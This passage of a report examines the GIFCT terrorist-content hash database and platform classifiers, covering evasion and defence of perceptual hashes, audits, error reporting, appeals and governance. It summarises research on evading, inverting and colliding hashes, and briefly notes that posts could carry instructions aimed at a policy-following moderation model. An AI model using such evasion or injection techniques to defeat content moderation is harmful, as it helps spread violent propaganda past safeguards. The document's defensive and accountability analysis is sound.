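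A platform could loosen its cut-off in response. Jain and colleagues estimate that, on encrypted messaging services, cut-offs loose enough to make their attack harder would probably flag more than a billion images a day. Adding the altered versions to the database wouldn't help much either, because the attack can produce a different one each time. Madden and colleagues propose randomly flipping some bits of the hashes that an attacker sees. With a tenth of the bits flipped, the attack success rate against PhotoDNA at the 30% target fell from 92% to 27%. This can't protect PDQ from an attacker who runs its public code and sees the unaltered hashes.

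Most people who share propaganda don't need such attacks, because simple edits can also change the hash. In a separate test by Madden and colleagues, rotating 1,000 photographs by random angles changed at least 30% of the PDQ bits in every one, and a filter that darkens the edges did so in 44% of them. A computed change is worth the trouble only if the picture has to look untouched, and copies of the Christchurch video spread widely even with toolbars and screen edges in view.

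### A defence for hashes based on neural networks

NeuralHash is a deep perceptual hash, a newer kind of hash computed by a trained neural network. *Learning to Break Deep Perceptual Hashing* (2021) found it easy to evade, sometimes with trivial edits. *Double Down on Defense* (Sun, Kim and colleagues, August 2026) presents a way to protect such hashes without retraining the network.

Their system, DualShield, has two parts. In the first, when somebody uploads an image, the software adds random noise to both the upload and the listed original, compares them, repeats this many times and goes with the majority result. A change that only just crosses the cut-off in one comparison is less likely to cross it in most of them. In the second part, the publisher slightly alters an image before it goes online, so that later copies are harder to push past the cut-off.

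Sun and colleagues tested eight deep hashes. Attackers with full access evaded the unprotected hashes 98.6% of the time on average, and the DualShield defense reduced this to 11.8%. For attackers with limited access, DualShield reduced the rate from 20.6% to 1.3%. These averages include one hash that is useless in practice because it matched every pair of unrelated images in the test, but leaving it out changes the results only slightly.

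The defence suits a news agency tracking its own photographs much better than a platform looking for ISIS videos, because ISIS won't alter its propaganda to make it easier to detect. Without that alteration, the repeated comparisons reduced evasion only to 43.8% with full access and 18.0% with limited access. They also need the original image, which the GIFCT database does not hold. A member that contributes a hash could add hashes of many noisy versions of the image, but that would make the database many times larger.

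DualShield can also make ordinary copies harder to find. With it, one of the eight hashes missed 23.6% of copies with everyday edits such as cropping and rotation, up from 0.5%. Everyday edits are much more common than computed attacks, so a platform that added DualShield to that hash could easily miss more propaganda than before.

### Reconstructing an image from its hash

An attacker who obtains a hash list might try to recover the images it was made from. In *Perceptual Hash Inversion Attacks on Image-Based Sexual Abuse Removal Tools*, Hawkes, Weinert and colleagues (2024) trained a neural network on 1,000 celebrity portraits and their hashes, using a graphics card from 2015. The network could then turn the hash of a new portrait into an image with roughly the right hair, face shape and background. The attack worked best on PhotoDNA, but also worked to some extent on PDQ and NeuralHash.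 Hawkes and colleagues conclude that companies should protect hashes almost as carefully as the images.

Madden and colleagues mostly failed at the same task. They got some results with portraits and handwritten digits, mainly from PhotoDNA hashes, but nobody could have identified a person from the reconstructed faces. They recovered nothing meaningful with a varied set of photographs.

Whether an attacker can reconstruct an image from its hash depends more on the variety of the images than on the attacker's access. Portraits are so alike that a network can draw a typical face and use the hash to adjust the hair and shading. If the picture could show anything, a 256-bit hash contains far too little information to determine it. The danger is therefore greatest for collections of similar, private images, such as the intimate pictures that worry Hawkes and colleagues. Most of the material in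 the GIFCT database is more varied and has already circulated in public, though a reconstruction could still hint at a victim's appearance.

### Forced collisions and poisoned lists

The same kind of search can also make two different images match. *Adversarial collision attacks on image hashing functions* (2020) shows unrelated pictures that its attack altered until they all shared one hash. Different images can even match without an attack. *Exploiting and Defending Against the Approximate Linearity of Apple's NeuralHash* (2022) reports that people searching public image collections found unaltered pictures with the same NeuralHash.

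An attacker could poison a hash list by forcing a collision. Suppose someone makes a propaganda image with the same hash as a well-known news photograph. A moderator who sees only the propaganda adds its hash to the list, and every platform that deletes matches automatically then removes the photograph. The Colombian police cartoon shows how long a wrong entry can last, although it got into Meta's bank by mistake rather than through an attack.

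Forcing a match is harder than avoiding one because the hash has to land near a particular value, rather than anywhere beyond the cut-off. Madden and colleagues tried to bring images' hashes within 10% of a chosen hash and failed every time, for all three functions. They cite an earlier attack that brought PDQ hashes within 30% of a target for every image, but it took 600,000 tries and heavily distorted the pictures. A 30% difference is about 77 bits, more than twice Meta's cut-off. Full access to the hash function makes forcing a match easier, and researchers have used it to force collisions in NeuralHash.

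A human reviewer can easily stop this attack, since the two pictures look nothing alike. *Media Integrity and Authentication* (Young, Vaughan and colleagues, 2026) is a Microsoft report on verifying where images come from. It describes fingerprints as not reliable enough for high-confidence verification, but recommends them to investigators who examine images by hand.

Someone who can add entries to a hash database can make it flag harmless material without engineering a hash collision. When Apple planned in 2021 to scan customers' photos for known child sexual abuse images, critics feared that a government could press it to include hashes of other material. Apple later dropped the plan. Corrupting a classifier usually takes more work because it requires many false labels. A coordinated group could report a rival's posts in large numbers, but the false reports would affect training only if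 reviewers upheld them or the company used them as labels unchecked.

### Coded language and drift

Attackers can also compute small changes to a post that mislead a classifier, as they can with most neural networks. They usually can't see a platform's private classifier and learn only whether a post stays up. But a platform that uses a public model such as gpt-oss-safeguard gives attackers a copy to practise on, even if it keeps its policy secret. If the classifier is a model that follows a written policy, a post could also contain instructions aimed at the model, which is closely related to jailbreaking.

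Changing the words is usually simpler. A group can replace its name with a number, an emoji or a joke, and drop the replacement once moderators learn it. CyberWell, an organisation that monitors antisemitism online, gives some idea of how well such disguises work in *AI-Generated Antisemitism* (2026). It collected 307 AI-generated posts from January 2025 to February 2026 and found that platforms had removed 63.5% of them. The posts that stayed up mostly relied on coded language, humour, stereotypes or labels such as "#satire".

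Removal rates ranged from 88.2% on TikTok to 20% on X. Differences in the posts may explain part of that gap, but CyberWell points out that TikTok and Meta have more explicit rules on AI-generated content than YouTube and X. These rates don't measure a classifier's recall, because platforms also remove posts after user reports, and most of the posts were hateful but not terrorist.

A classifier gets worse as the material moves away from its training examples, even without deliberate evasion. Engineers call this drift. Suppose a classifier finds 90% of posts that use a group's old symbols and 40% of those that use new ones. Once half the group's posts use the new symbols, it finds 65% of them overall. A test on last year's labelled posts would still give 90%. The company has to keep labelling fresh samples to detect the loss.

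A code that moderators don't understand may also mean nothing to potential recruits, so a group's public propaganda probably can't become as obscure as messages between its members.

### Whether AI-made variants defeat hashing

Generative AI could lower the number of copies per variant. If each variant is uploaded c times and a platform adds its hash to the database after the first upload, matching can catch at most (c − 1)/c of the uploads. At the Christchurch average of about 1,900 copies per variant, this limit is above 99.9%. It falls to 50% at two copies and to zero if software gives every post its own version. People can already make variants different enough to escape one another's hashes by cropping or adding a border. AI would mainly make this faster, and would also allow changes that are harder to undo, such as a new narrator or redrawn scenes.

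Forecasts of this kind are common. For example, a GIFCT (2025) working group concluded that generative models allow extremists to mass-produce and refine text, images, video and coded messages, often to evade moderation. The group rated each threat's likelihood and impact based on its members' expertise and evidence from known attacks and plots. The group did not count variants, and the article it cites on evasion dates from October 2022, a month before ChatGPT was released.

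CyberWell counted 307 AI-generated posts, 98.4% of which dated from June 2025 or later. This is good evidence that AI-generated hate has become common on large platforms, though the exact percentage depends on how CyberWell searched. The posts were new propaganda, which hash matching would miss at first whether a person or a model had made it. They don't show that anyone was using AI to get a known video past a hash list.

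The GIFCT database doesn't show a large increase in variants either. Between March 2023 and the end of 2025, the number of distinct images in it grew by less than a fifth, and the number of distinct videos fell. This evidence isn't conclusive, because the database doesn't include variants that members failed to find.

Matching can still be useful against new AI propaganda once a post becomes popular. CyberWell's 307 posts had more than 30 million views, an average of about 100,000 each. When people download and repost a popular video, they create ordinary copies, which a platform can block if it has listed the video. A network of automated accounts that posted a different version each time would evade matching, and the platform would have to rely on its classifier, user reports and the accounts' behaviour.

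## What outsiders can see, check and appeal

Platforms have a reason to keep their detectors secret, because attackers can more easily evade a detector they can study. But secrecy stops researchers, regulators and users from finding mistakes. To check a removal system, an outsider needs to read its rule, see the items it acts on, measure its errors and contest its decisions. Neither the GIFCT database nor a typical platform's classifier allows all four.

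| | GIFCT database | A platform's classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Can outsiders read the rule? | Yes, GIFCT publishes its taxonomy | They can read the platform's policy, but not the rule the model has learned |
| Can they see the items? | No, member companies hold the originals and outsiders can't search the hashes | No, platforms rarely publish training examples or removed posts |
| Can they measure the errors? | No, they have only summaries of members' feedback | Partly, from their own tests and the error rates that EU law requires |
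| Can they contest a decision? | They can appeal to the platform that removed a post, but not against the entry | They can appeal against the removal, but winning may not change the model |

### Reading a list of hashes

Parts of the taxonomy are specific. For example, GIFCT (2022) lets members add footage filmed by an attacker but not footage from bystanders. Outsiders can't check whether members follow this rule, because a PDQ hash is a string of 64 characters that looks random whatever the picture shows. The labels wouldn't help much, since they record only what the contributing company believed. Reconstructing images from hashes is too unreliable to replace the originals.

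GIFCT's staff had no access to the originals either, so in 2022 they asked several members to check random samples of the hashes those members had contributed. The members reported no significant quality errors, only a very small number of wrong labels and even fewer items that didn't fit the taxonomy.

This is weak evidence of accuracy, because the companies were checking their own work and GIFCT did not publish how many hashes they checked or how many were wrong. Errors were slightly more common among hashes that another member had commented on, so comments seem to help only a little in finding errors.

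Another company's comments did uncover one clear mistake that year. The contributor rechecked two hashes and found that they belonged to a music video that was not violent, graphic or explicit, which nobody could have discovered from the list alone.

### What GIFCT counts

GIFCT's annual reports give the number of hashes and distinct items, the share with each label, and the names of the companies with access. In its reports for 2022 and 2023, GIFCT also stated that no government had formally requested data from the database. GIFCT announces emergencies on its website as they happen, and its *News & Updates* page has notices from October 2026 about attacks in Kuching, Malaysia, and Bistrița, Romania.

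The chapters on the database don't give an independent error rate, the number of uploads that matched a hash, or the number that platforms removed as a result. GIFCT may not have the figures for matches and removals. According to a case study quoted in the Counter Extremism Project's *GIFCT Webinar Reveals Little About Use of Hashing Database*, members need not report a match to anyone or act on it. The Counter Extremism Project, a campaign group, finds this disturbing, but a member's freedom not to act also protects news reports that contain a listed clip. The lack of a reporting requirement is more serious, because nobody can add up the effects of matches if members don't report them.

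*Human Rights Assessment* (Allison-Hope, Andersen and Morgan, 2021), a review that GIFCT commissioned from the consultancy BSR, recommended developing metrics on how members use the database. In its 2022 report, GIFCT put this off for further consideration in 2023. GIFCT's chapters on the database for 2023, 2024 and 2025 contain no such metrics.

Even the published figures are hard to compare from year to year. GIFCT's *2023 Annual Transparency Report* (2024) gives the label for glorifying terrorist acts a share of 62%, and the next year's report gives it 75.94%. Most of the apparent rise comes from a change in the calculation. The four shares for 2023 add up to 86%, so they are evidently shares of all hashes, whereas those for 2024 add up to 100% and cover only hashes with a behavioural label. The 2023 figure would be about 72% if it were calculated the same way as the 2024 one.

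Other changes are real but not fully explained. At the end of 2023, about 9% of the 2.3 million hashes, or some 207,000, carried the label for the Udaipur killing. The percentages that GIFCT published for the end of 2024 imply only about 121,000. Even allowing for rounding, more than 60,000 hashes must have lost the label or left the database within a year. GIFCT says that members reviewed their hashes in 2024 and removed some that they no longer needed. Outsiders can't tell whether the members were removing redundant copies or correcting mistakes.

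Outsiders also cannot tell how many entries members delete each year. GIFCT reports that members added about 123,500 hashes in 2025 and that the database grew by the same number. Both can be true only if members deleted almost nothing.

### What a 2% feedback rate shows

At the end of 2025, about 2% of the hashes, roughly 48,000, had feedback from another member, and the vast majority of that feedback was agreement. GIFCT used to publish more detail.

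| Date | Hashes with feedback | Share of these that a member considered outside the taxonomy |
|---|---:|---:|
| October 2022 | 34,014 (1.63%) | 6% |
| End of 2023 | about 45,000 (2%) | under 0.01% |
| End of 2024 | about 2% | not given |
| End of 2025 | about 2% | not given |

Six per cent of 34,014 is about 2,000 disputed hashes. A year later, "under 0.01%" of 45,000 would be fewer than five. Members may have deleted most of the disputed hashes or resolved their disagreements, or GIFCT may have changed how it counts. Its 2023 report doesn't explain the drop, but it does give a 5% rate for disputes about labels.

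The feedback shows that companies other than the contributor have looked at some of the listed items and mostly agreed with the decision to list them. It can't give an error rate for the other 98% of the database. In 2022, GIFCT warned against extrapolating from the feedback, because the hashes that receive it are not a representative sample. Members comment on what they come across, which probably favours widely shared items. The 34,014 hashes represented only about 9,000 distinct items, so one opinion about a video can count several times.

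Agreement about an entry also says nothing about context errors, such as deleting a news report that shows a correctly listed ISIS film.

A much smaller random sample would be more informative than comments that members choose to make, which can't support an estimate of the overall error rate, however many there are. If specialists checked 3,000 randomly chosen items and found no mistakes, they could be 95% confident that no more than about 0.1% of all items were wrong.

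### When the original is gone

GIFCT said in 2022 that a hash generally stays in the database after a member deletes the original item at the end of its retention period. But the member may also withdraw the hash. The company that had listed the music video did this with other hashes it could no longer check.

If a member keeps a hash when the original is unavailable, nobody can verify the hash against it. If the member deletes the hash, platforms lose an entry that may have been useful, and auditors can't check whether it was a mistake. An audit of the remaining entries could then find few errors even if the deleted ones had caused many wrong removals.

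If a new upload has the same SHA-256 hash as a listed file, the reviewer has an exact copy of the missing original. A perceptual match is less useful because, when the upload is harmless, the reviewer can't tell whether the entry was wrong or the software matched two different images.

Young and colleagues recommend access controls, logging and backups to protect hash databases from tampering. A permanent log of who added, relabelled or deleted each entry, and why, would also let auditors count corrections after the hashes had been deleted, though not judge whether each correction was right.

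### The START review

In 2024, researchers from START, a terrorism research centre at the University of Maryland, led GIFCT's review of its database. According to GIFCT's *Year Four Working Groups* page, the plan was to meet about five times between April and October, examine the inclusion criteria, identify gaps and suggest expansions. Company representatives took part, as did experts from six government and civil society organisations.

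The review led to recommendations on transparency and accuracy, which GIFCT (2025) promised in February 2025 to implement that year. The review also found barriers that keep members from giving feedback. In its report for 2024, GIFCT said it was working on these barriers and looking for ways to measure progress.

There is little public evidence that this has happened. The feedback rate was still about 2% at the end of 2025. GIFCT's chapter on the database for that year includes no measure of progress and doesn't mention START. Unlike the previous year's chapter, it states that GIFCT can now create hashes itself, but it doesn't connect this with the review.

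Outside experts also appear to have a smaller role in the next stage. GIFCT's *Year Six Working Groups* page describes a 2026 group on detecting threats and sharing information, made up of teams from member companies and companies working towards membership.

GIFCT was more open about the 2021 human rights assessment. In 2022 it published a table showing its progress on each recommendation. A similar table for START's recommendations would show which ones GIFCT has carried out.

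### Testing a classifier from outside

Outsiders can test a classifier on items whose correct labels they know, though nobody can read its rule in its weights. They can run a public model such as gpt-oss-safeguard on their own computers, but they won't know what policy a platform gives it. To test a platform's private classifier, they have to post the items and see which ones the platform removes.

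Pairs of test posts that differ in only one way are especially useful, such as the same news report in English and Arabic, or with and without an ISIS flag in the picture. If the platform removes the Arabic versions three times as often and the accounts are otherwise alike, the language is probably the cause. The test can't show which part of the system is responsible, because a classifier, a hash match, a user report or a human reviewer could have led to the removals.

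Small tests can also miss error rates that matter on a large platform. If a tester posts 1,000 acceptable items and the platform removes none, the false-alarm rate could still be as high as 0.3%, at 95% confidence. With a million acceptable posts a day, that would mean 3,000 wrong removals daily.

Testing for misses is harder because it requires real propaganda. Posting it may be illegal, expose other users to it or get the test account banned. A platform could instead let approved testers submit items privately and receive only the classifier's decision. It could also limit tries per item, since most of the computed attacks on hashes needed thousands.

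Outsiders can test a hash list in the same way, but only for items they already suspect. Posting the Colombian police cartoon could have revealed that something in Meta's system was blocking it, but outsiders would have had no reason to try it unless they had heard of an earlier removal.

### Error rates under the Digital Services Act

Article 15 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires all but small online services to publish a report at least once a year on their automated moderation, including indicators of its accuracy and its possible rate of error. Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must report every six months and break down the accuracy figures by official EU language. The breakdown need not cover Arabic, which is not an official EU language, even though many of the documented mistakes in moderating extremist content involve Arabic posts.

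The Act doesn't prescribe a formula for the error rate. A hypothetical platform screens 50 million posts and automatically removes 100,000, of which 10,000 are acceptable. Users appeal 5,000 of the removals, and 2,000 appeals succeed. The platform could calculate its error rate in at least four ways.

| Calculation | Error rate |
|---|---:|
| Wrong removals as a share of all posts screened | 0.02% |
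| Successful appeals as a share of all automatic removals | 2% |
| Wrong removals as a share of all automatic removals | 10% |
| Successful appeals as a share of all appeals | 40% |

All four rates describe the same system, and none includes the violating posts it missed. The 10% figure is the most useful for judging removals, but to estimate it the platform has to recheck a random sample of removed posts. The two rates based on appeals are easier to calculate, but they depend heavily on who appeals. Companies have had to collect data for standard EU reporting templates since July 2025, which makes their reports easier to compare, but readers still have to check how each company decided that a removal was wrong.

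An overall error rate for automated moderation also combines matching with classifiers, and terrorism with other subjects. A platform that mostly removes spam can have a low rate while making many mistakes about terrorism. The duty to report applies to platforms that use the GIFCT database but not to GIFCT, which hosts no users' posts.

### Appeals

GIFCT requires its members to accept appeals from users, but its published procedures don't include a way for users to challenge an entry in the database. If a platform deletes a video because of a wrong entry, the uploader has to appeal to that platform. Even if the appeal succeeds, the entry stays in the database until its contributor withdraws it. The platform can prompt a withdrawal by recording its disagreement, but neither the platform nor the contributor is required to act. Meta left the police cartoon in its own bank after 210 successful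 appeals, so corrections that require two companies to act are probably even less reliable.

The uploader may not know that a shared hash was involved. Under the Digital Services Act, a platform must explain a removal and disclose whether it used automation, but it doesn't have to name the hash list or the company that contributed the entry. Users in the EU have at least six months to complain to the platform, which must not decide complaints by software alone. They can also take the case to a certified dispute body, whose decisions don't bind the platform.

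These rights also apply when a classifier caused the removal. A successful appeal restores the post, but the classifier will keep flagging similar posts unless the company retrains it or changes its threshold.

### Secrecy and partial disclosure

BSR discussed the risks of disclosure in its advice on Lantern, a programme through which companies share signals about child sexual abuse. Disclosing how the programme works could help malicious users manipulate it. It could also expose companies to legal scrutiny, which might discourage them from taking part, and could attract governments that want to coerce companies into handing over user information. These concerns apply to terrorist content too.

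A propagandist who has the original picture and the public PDQ code can evade matching without seeing the hash list, so the risk of evasion is a weaker argument for keeping the list secret than it seems. With the list, they could also learn which pictures and altered versions platforms have already found. That is a good reason not to publish it, but it doesn't justify withholding error rates or the number of matches and deletions.

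The originals are harder to share. In Britain, for instance, possessing information likely to be useful to a terrorist can be a crime unless the person has a reasonable excuse. The families of victims shown in videos of killings may also not want more people to see the footage. Auditors may therefore have to examine the material at the company that holds it.

BSR suggests giving the public some information and a selected group more. GIFCT could publish yearly totals of matches, removals, successful appeals and deleted entries, and let vetted auditors examine a random sample of listed items. If two specialists each spent ten minutes on every item in a sample of 3,000, the audit would take 1,000 hours, about six months' work for one person. If they found 30 wrong entries, the estimated error rate would be 1%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.7% to 1.4%, or about 2,900 to 5,700 of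 the 408,000 items in the database.

The auditors would also need a random sample of matches, because the harm from a wrong entry depends on how often it matches. One popular picture, wrongly listed, can cause thousands of wrong removals. Members would have to keep records of their matches, and the auditors would have to treat items without a surviving original as unverified rather than correct.

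News agencies and war-crimes archives could help check the database without seeing its contents. An archive could compute hashes of its own videos, and an auditor could compare them with the database and investigate the matches. Some matches would be videos listed by mistake, and others would be real propaganda that the archive has good reason to keep. The auditor could publish only the totals, to avoid revealing which videos were listed.

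Companies can pay for such an audit without controlling its findings. GIFCT funded the 2021 human rights assessment, but BSR kept editorial control. GIFCT could also involve the Independent Advisory Council it announced in November 2026.

Article 40 of the Digital Services Act already lets vetted researchers request internal data from the largest platforms to study systemic risks in the EU. They could ask YouTube or Facebook how often shared hashes led to removals and how often the platform later reversed them. The platform can ask the regulator to amend a request that would expose trade secrets or weaken its security. Researchers can't use Article 40 to get data from GIFCT or from a small file-hosting service, where one moderator may be deleting matches without looking at them.

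## Who decides what counts as extremist

Even if an audit found that every item in the GIFCT database fits the taxonomy, people could still object that the taxonomy covers the wrong things. In its early years, the taxonomy covered hardly any far-right propaganda. GIFCT has since widened it, and the wider criteria leave more to the judgement of the companies that use them.

### Starting from the UN list

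The founding companies limited the database to images and videos that a member had removed from its own service as terrorist content and that came from an organisation on a UN Security Council sanctions list. GIFCT (2021) explains that there was no agreed international definition of terrorism, and that the UN list gave the companies common ground.

The list was also easy to apply. Moderators at two companies may disagree about whether a video is extremist, but they can quickly agree on whether ISIS is on the UN list. If a government asked a company to add an opposition group's videos to the database, the company could answer that the UN had not listed the group.

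GIFCT's accounts differ slightly on which list this was. The 2021 account names the Security Council's Consolidated List and mentions al-Qaeda, the Taliban and ISIS. GIFCT's report for 2025 names the narrower list under Resolution 1267, which covers al-Qaeda and ISIS. Either way, the database's scope depended on what governments could agree on. The committee that keeps the 1267 list decides by consensus, so a single state can hold up a listing.

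Far-right attackers fell outside this scope because most of them act alone or in loose online networks that the UN has not listed. GIFCT gave three examples of documents members could not add: the 1,518-page text Anders Breivik released before killing 77 people in Norway in 2011, the Christchurch gunman's essay, and a tract by the man who killed 23 people at a Walmart in El Paso, Texas, in 2019. All three were also ineligible because the database did not accept PDFs. GIFCT considered the gap dangerous because such attackers read one another's writing. The Christchurch gunman named Breivik as an inspiration, and the El Paso gunman named the Christchurch gunman.

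In July 2021, about 93% of the hashed content related to UN-listed organisations. The other 7% came from the attacks in Christchurch, Halle and Glendale, Arizona. These figures cover only what the companies shared. YouTube or Facebook could delete a far-right manifesto under its own rules but could not use the database to help a smaller member find the same file.

### Attackers' footage and manifestos

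GIFCT made the first exception after the Christchurch attack in March 2019. It created a separate section of the database for the attack video because the video was spreading across many platforms and the New Zealand authorities had declared it illegal. The next month GIFCT turned the exception into the Content Incident Protocol. The protocol covered real terrorist, extremist or mass-violence events that somebody had recorded or livestreamed, if the footage showed murder or attempted murder and was spreading on members' platforms or seemed certain to.

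These conditions apply whatever the attacker's ideology or group membership, but they require the attack to have been filmed. The El Paso gunman published only a text, which members still could not add to the database.

In 2021 GIFCT interviewed all its members about expanding the taxonomy and commissioned papers from outside experts. Two academics, Daniel Byman and Chris Meserole, recommended criteria that would apply to any ideology and cover an item's content as well as its producer. Digital Watch's *Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism expands its database* lists the three categories GIFCT then added: attackers' manifestos in PDF form, PDFs with a terrorist organisation's branding, and web addresses where Tech Against Terrorism had found terrorist content.

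| Period | What members could newly add | Who decides whether an item qualifies |
|---|---|---|
| From the start | Images and videos from UN-listed organisations | The Security Council lists the organisation, and a member judges the item |
| From 2019 | Footage by attackers or their accomplices | GIFCT declares that the attack qualifies, and a member identifies the footage |
| After 2021 | Attackers' manifestos and branded publications | A member applies GIFCT's written criteria |

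GIFCT now describes its taxonomy as based on behaviour, although it still has labels for UN-listed organisations and particular attacks. GIFCT's Operating Board must formally decide that an attack qualifies before members can share hashes of the attacker's footage under a new incident label. In 2025 GIFCT and its members alerted one another to 113 violent incidents. GIFCT activated its emergency procedures for 14 of them and opened hash sharing for two, the stabbings in Pirkkala, Finland, and Odintsovo, Russia. Many attackers produce no footage, so the low number doesn't mean that the board was especially strict.

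It is hard to tell how far the expansion has corrected the imbalance. The database still held only about 200 texts at the end of 2025. The labels for Christchurch, Halle and Buffalo, all far-right attacks, together covered about 169,000 hashes, or 7% of the total, which is close to the share for Christchurch and Halle alone in 2021. But this count would miss far-right propaganda with only a behavioural label, and GIFCT's report for 2025 has no breakdown by ideology.

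### The board and its advisers

Three of GIFCT's founders, Meta, Microsoft and YouTube, have permanent seats on the Operating Board. The fourth founder, X, left GIFCT in 2025, saying it wanted to focus on its own trust and safety work. Members elect up to two other companies to the board each year, and chose Discord and Twitch for 2026. GIFCT's *Governance* names Meta as the chair for that year.

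The companies on GIFCT's board also provide its operating budget. If each seat has one vote, the three founders can outvote the two elected members. GIFCT (2026) reported in November that it was opening another elected seat, which would leave the founders with three of six votes. By then GIFCT had 44 members, and the election was still under way.

In their 2021 human rights assessment for BSR, Allison-Hope and colleagues called a board made up only of founding companies unsustainable in the medium to long term. They recommended that GIFCT review, within a few years, whether to let people from outside the industry share in its decisions. GIFCT presents its elected board seats as a response to the assessment. The elections give smaller companies a voice, but every voting member is still a company.

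Outsiders have had an advisory role. The rules of the Independent Advisory Committee gave civil society a majority and barred government representatives from chairing it. Member governments had to belong to the Freedom Online Coalition, a group of states committed to supporting human rights online. Besides the committee's officers, GIFCT listed ten members from civil society, two from intergovernmental bodies (the EU and the UN) and six from governments: Australia, Canada, France, Germany, the Netherlands and New Zealand. No government from Africa, Asia or Latin America was listed, although the taxonomy also affects people there.

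In November 2026 GIFCT announced a new Independent Advisory Council as part of its move to what it calls a "more flexible, integrated, and expertise-driven model". A more flexible body could bring in specialists on the region or language a decision concerns. It could also be weaker if its members no longer have a fixed right to advise the board, or if civil society loses its guaranteed majority.

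Companies can leave, as X did, which limits the board's power over them. But only members can use the database, so a small platform that objects to one part of the taxonomy would lose access to all the hashes if it left. It is usually better off staying and ignoring the entries it disagrees with, though users whose videos are removed can neither leave the database nor ignore its entries.

### The content cartel argument

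In *The Rise of Content Cartels*, Douek (2020) calls platforms a "cartel" when they cooperate to remove content or users without adequate oversight. Civil society organisations raised similar objections in a letter to GIFCT the same year. The argument is that shared lists concentrate power over speech in a few companies, that governments can pressure those companies without passing a law, and that the lists tend to expand from material almost everyone condemns to disputed material. If all three claims are true, a few companies and governments can restrict more and more speech on many platforms at once, with little risk of being held responsible.

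#### Concentrated power

Douek argues that when a large platform decides that a video glorifies terrorism, it also decides for smaller members of the database, which have no time to check each item. The public may then mistake one company's judgement for a consensus that many companies reached independently. Some people interviewed by Allison-Hope and colleagues similarly feared that the few large companies that contributed most of the hashes would export their rules to the rest of the internet.

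GIFCT's main reply is that each member decides for itself what to do about a match. Allison-Hope and colleagues add that some companies use only certain categories of hashes, and that people familiar with small companies said those companies often review content by hand because they lack the technology to automate. This is a good reply where it applies, but the evidence for it comes from interviews in 2020 and 2021, and free models have since made automation much easier.

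The same interviews also support Douek on one point. Large companies supply most of the database's entries but depend on them least. They described the database as a source of tips that added to their own much bigger efforts, whereas small companies said it greatly increased the amount they removed.

Douek accepts that a small platform without the database may do worse. Before JustPaste.it joined GIFCT, its only employee was struggling to moderate ISIS propaganda in Arabic, and one option was to remove all Arabic content. That would have silenced far more innocent users than a few bad hashes could. Concentration is a drawback of sharing, but a small platform's alternative is often a cruder rule, not more careful judgement.

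#### Informal pressure from governments

The history of the database supports this premise well. Technology companies had shared hashes of child sexual abuse images for years, but in early 2016 they hesitated to do the same for terrorist content, partly because they expected governments to ask for additions. They announced the shared list by the end of that year. Douek attributes the change to EU legislators, who threatened after the attacks in Paris and Brussels to pass a law unless the companies acted "voluntarily".

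Governments also make mistakes when they ask for removals directly. In April 2019 a French police unit asked the Internet Archive, a non-profit digital library, to remove material at more than 500 web addresses as terrorist propaganda. The list included Project Gutenberg's page of public-domain books, a large collection of Grateful Dead recordings and a page of broadcasts from C-SPAN, the American public affairs channel. The Internet Archive could see who had sent the request and object publicly. But when a company adds a hash to a shared database because an official suggested it, other members see only the company's entry, not the official's suggestion.

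Governments cannot add hashes to the GIFCT database themselves. Allison-Hope and colleagues wanted to keep this rule but make governments' indirect influence visible. They recommended checking every government suggestion against the taxonomy, labelling any resulting entry with the government's name, and publishing how many suggestions each government made and how many GIFCT or its members accepted. The labels described in GIFCT's report for 2025 record behaviour, incidents and UN listings, but not who suggested an item.

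There is strong evidence that governments pushed companies into building the database, but much less evidence that they influence particular entries. Informal pressure leaves few records, so the lack of evidence is not very reassuring. Douek also points out that a shared standard can help a small company resist government pressure, because the company can cite it when an official demands a removal that goes further than the standard.

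#### Scope creep

Douek traces hash sharing from child sexual abuse images to terrorist content, and then to proposals for similar deepfake databases and for cooperation against disinformation and hate speech. Each category is harder to define than the last. An image of child abuse is illegal almost everywhere and harmful in every context. But a journalist may have good reason to show an ISIS video, and a deepfake may be a joke.

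Mistakes have occurred even with child abuse images, the clearest category. In 2008 the Internet Watch Foundation, which runs a British list of such images, added the cover of a Scorpions album. Internet providers then blocked the band's Wikipedia article, and most people in Britain temporarily could not edit Wikipedia.

The GIFCT taxonomy has also expanded, from listed organisations to attackers' footage and then to documents. But each expansion filled a gap that GIFCT could identify. The most serious human rights criticism of the original scope was that it was too narrow. Allison-Hope and colleagues found that counterterrorism had focused disproportionately on Islamist groups, and that a database with the same focus could perpetuate discrimination against Muslims.

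GIFCT largely accepted this. In *HRIA Response Letter by Nick Rasmussen* (2021), GIFCT's executive director replied that the taxonomy review was part of an effort to address the bias. GIFCT's *A Human Rights-Based Approach to Preventing Terrorist and Violent Extremist Exploitation* (2021) also presented the expansion as a way to correct bias and cover more kinds of terrorist content.

The two criticisms are hard to address together. GIFCT could reduce the bias by adding far-right material, but that meant moving away from the list that had kept the scope narrow. It could instead have made the proportions look fairer by removing Islamist groups' material from the database, but members would then have found less ISIS propaganda and no more material from the Christchurch gunman's followers.

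Allison-Hope and colleagues tried to solve this by recommending narrow criteria based on behaviour. They argued that group-based definitions can stigmatise whole communities and don't suit far-right violence, where attackers often belong to no group. They also wanted explicit limits to keep ordinary hate speech and non-violent extremism out of the database. They proposed a "common understanding" of terrorism that companies could adapt, rather than a binding definition, which they considered a task for governments.

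Behavioural criteria are fairer between ideologies, but they require more interpretation. Suppose someone posts a poem mourning a dead militant. Under the original rule, a moderator had to find out whether a listed organisation had produced it, whereas under a behavioural rule the moderator has to decide whether mourning the man praises what he did. In 2021 GIFCT's label for glorification covered content that "glorifies, praises, condones, or celebrates attacks after the fact". Moderators can easily disagree about what "praises" or "condones" an attack, especially when they are judging a poem in translation.

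Douek would instead have platforms share detection tools, with proper oversight, for content that is illegal, relatively easy to define and too hard for small companies to find alone. Footage like the Christchurch video might qualify. For lawful content whose status people dispute, such as "glorification of terrorism", Douek would have each platform make its own rule and defend it publicly.

A strict version of that test would remove most of the GIFCT database, because roughly 70% of hashes are labelled as glorification. Many of these are probably official ISIS videos, which are illegal to distribute in some countries and fairly easy to recognise. A more careful version would therefore keep them but remove posts by sympathisers who praise an attack in their own words or pictures. GIFCT could publish separate figures for official propaganda and other glorifying content, so outsiders could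 see how much of the database is in dispute.

#### Whether to share at all

Participants in the Global Network Initiative's 2025 discussion shared many of these worries. They warned that inconsistent definitions make scope creep more likely and that governments were showing more interest in the databases. They also expected wrongful enforcement to fall mainly on people whom governments already watch or marginalise, such as Muslims and speakers of minority languages. But they did not want companies to stop sharing, and one participant thought stopping would probably be the greater risk to human rights.

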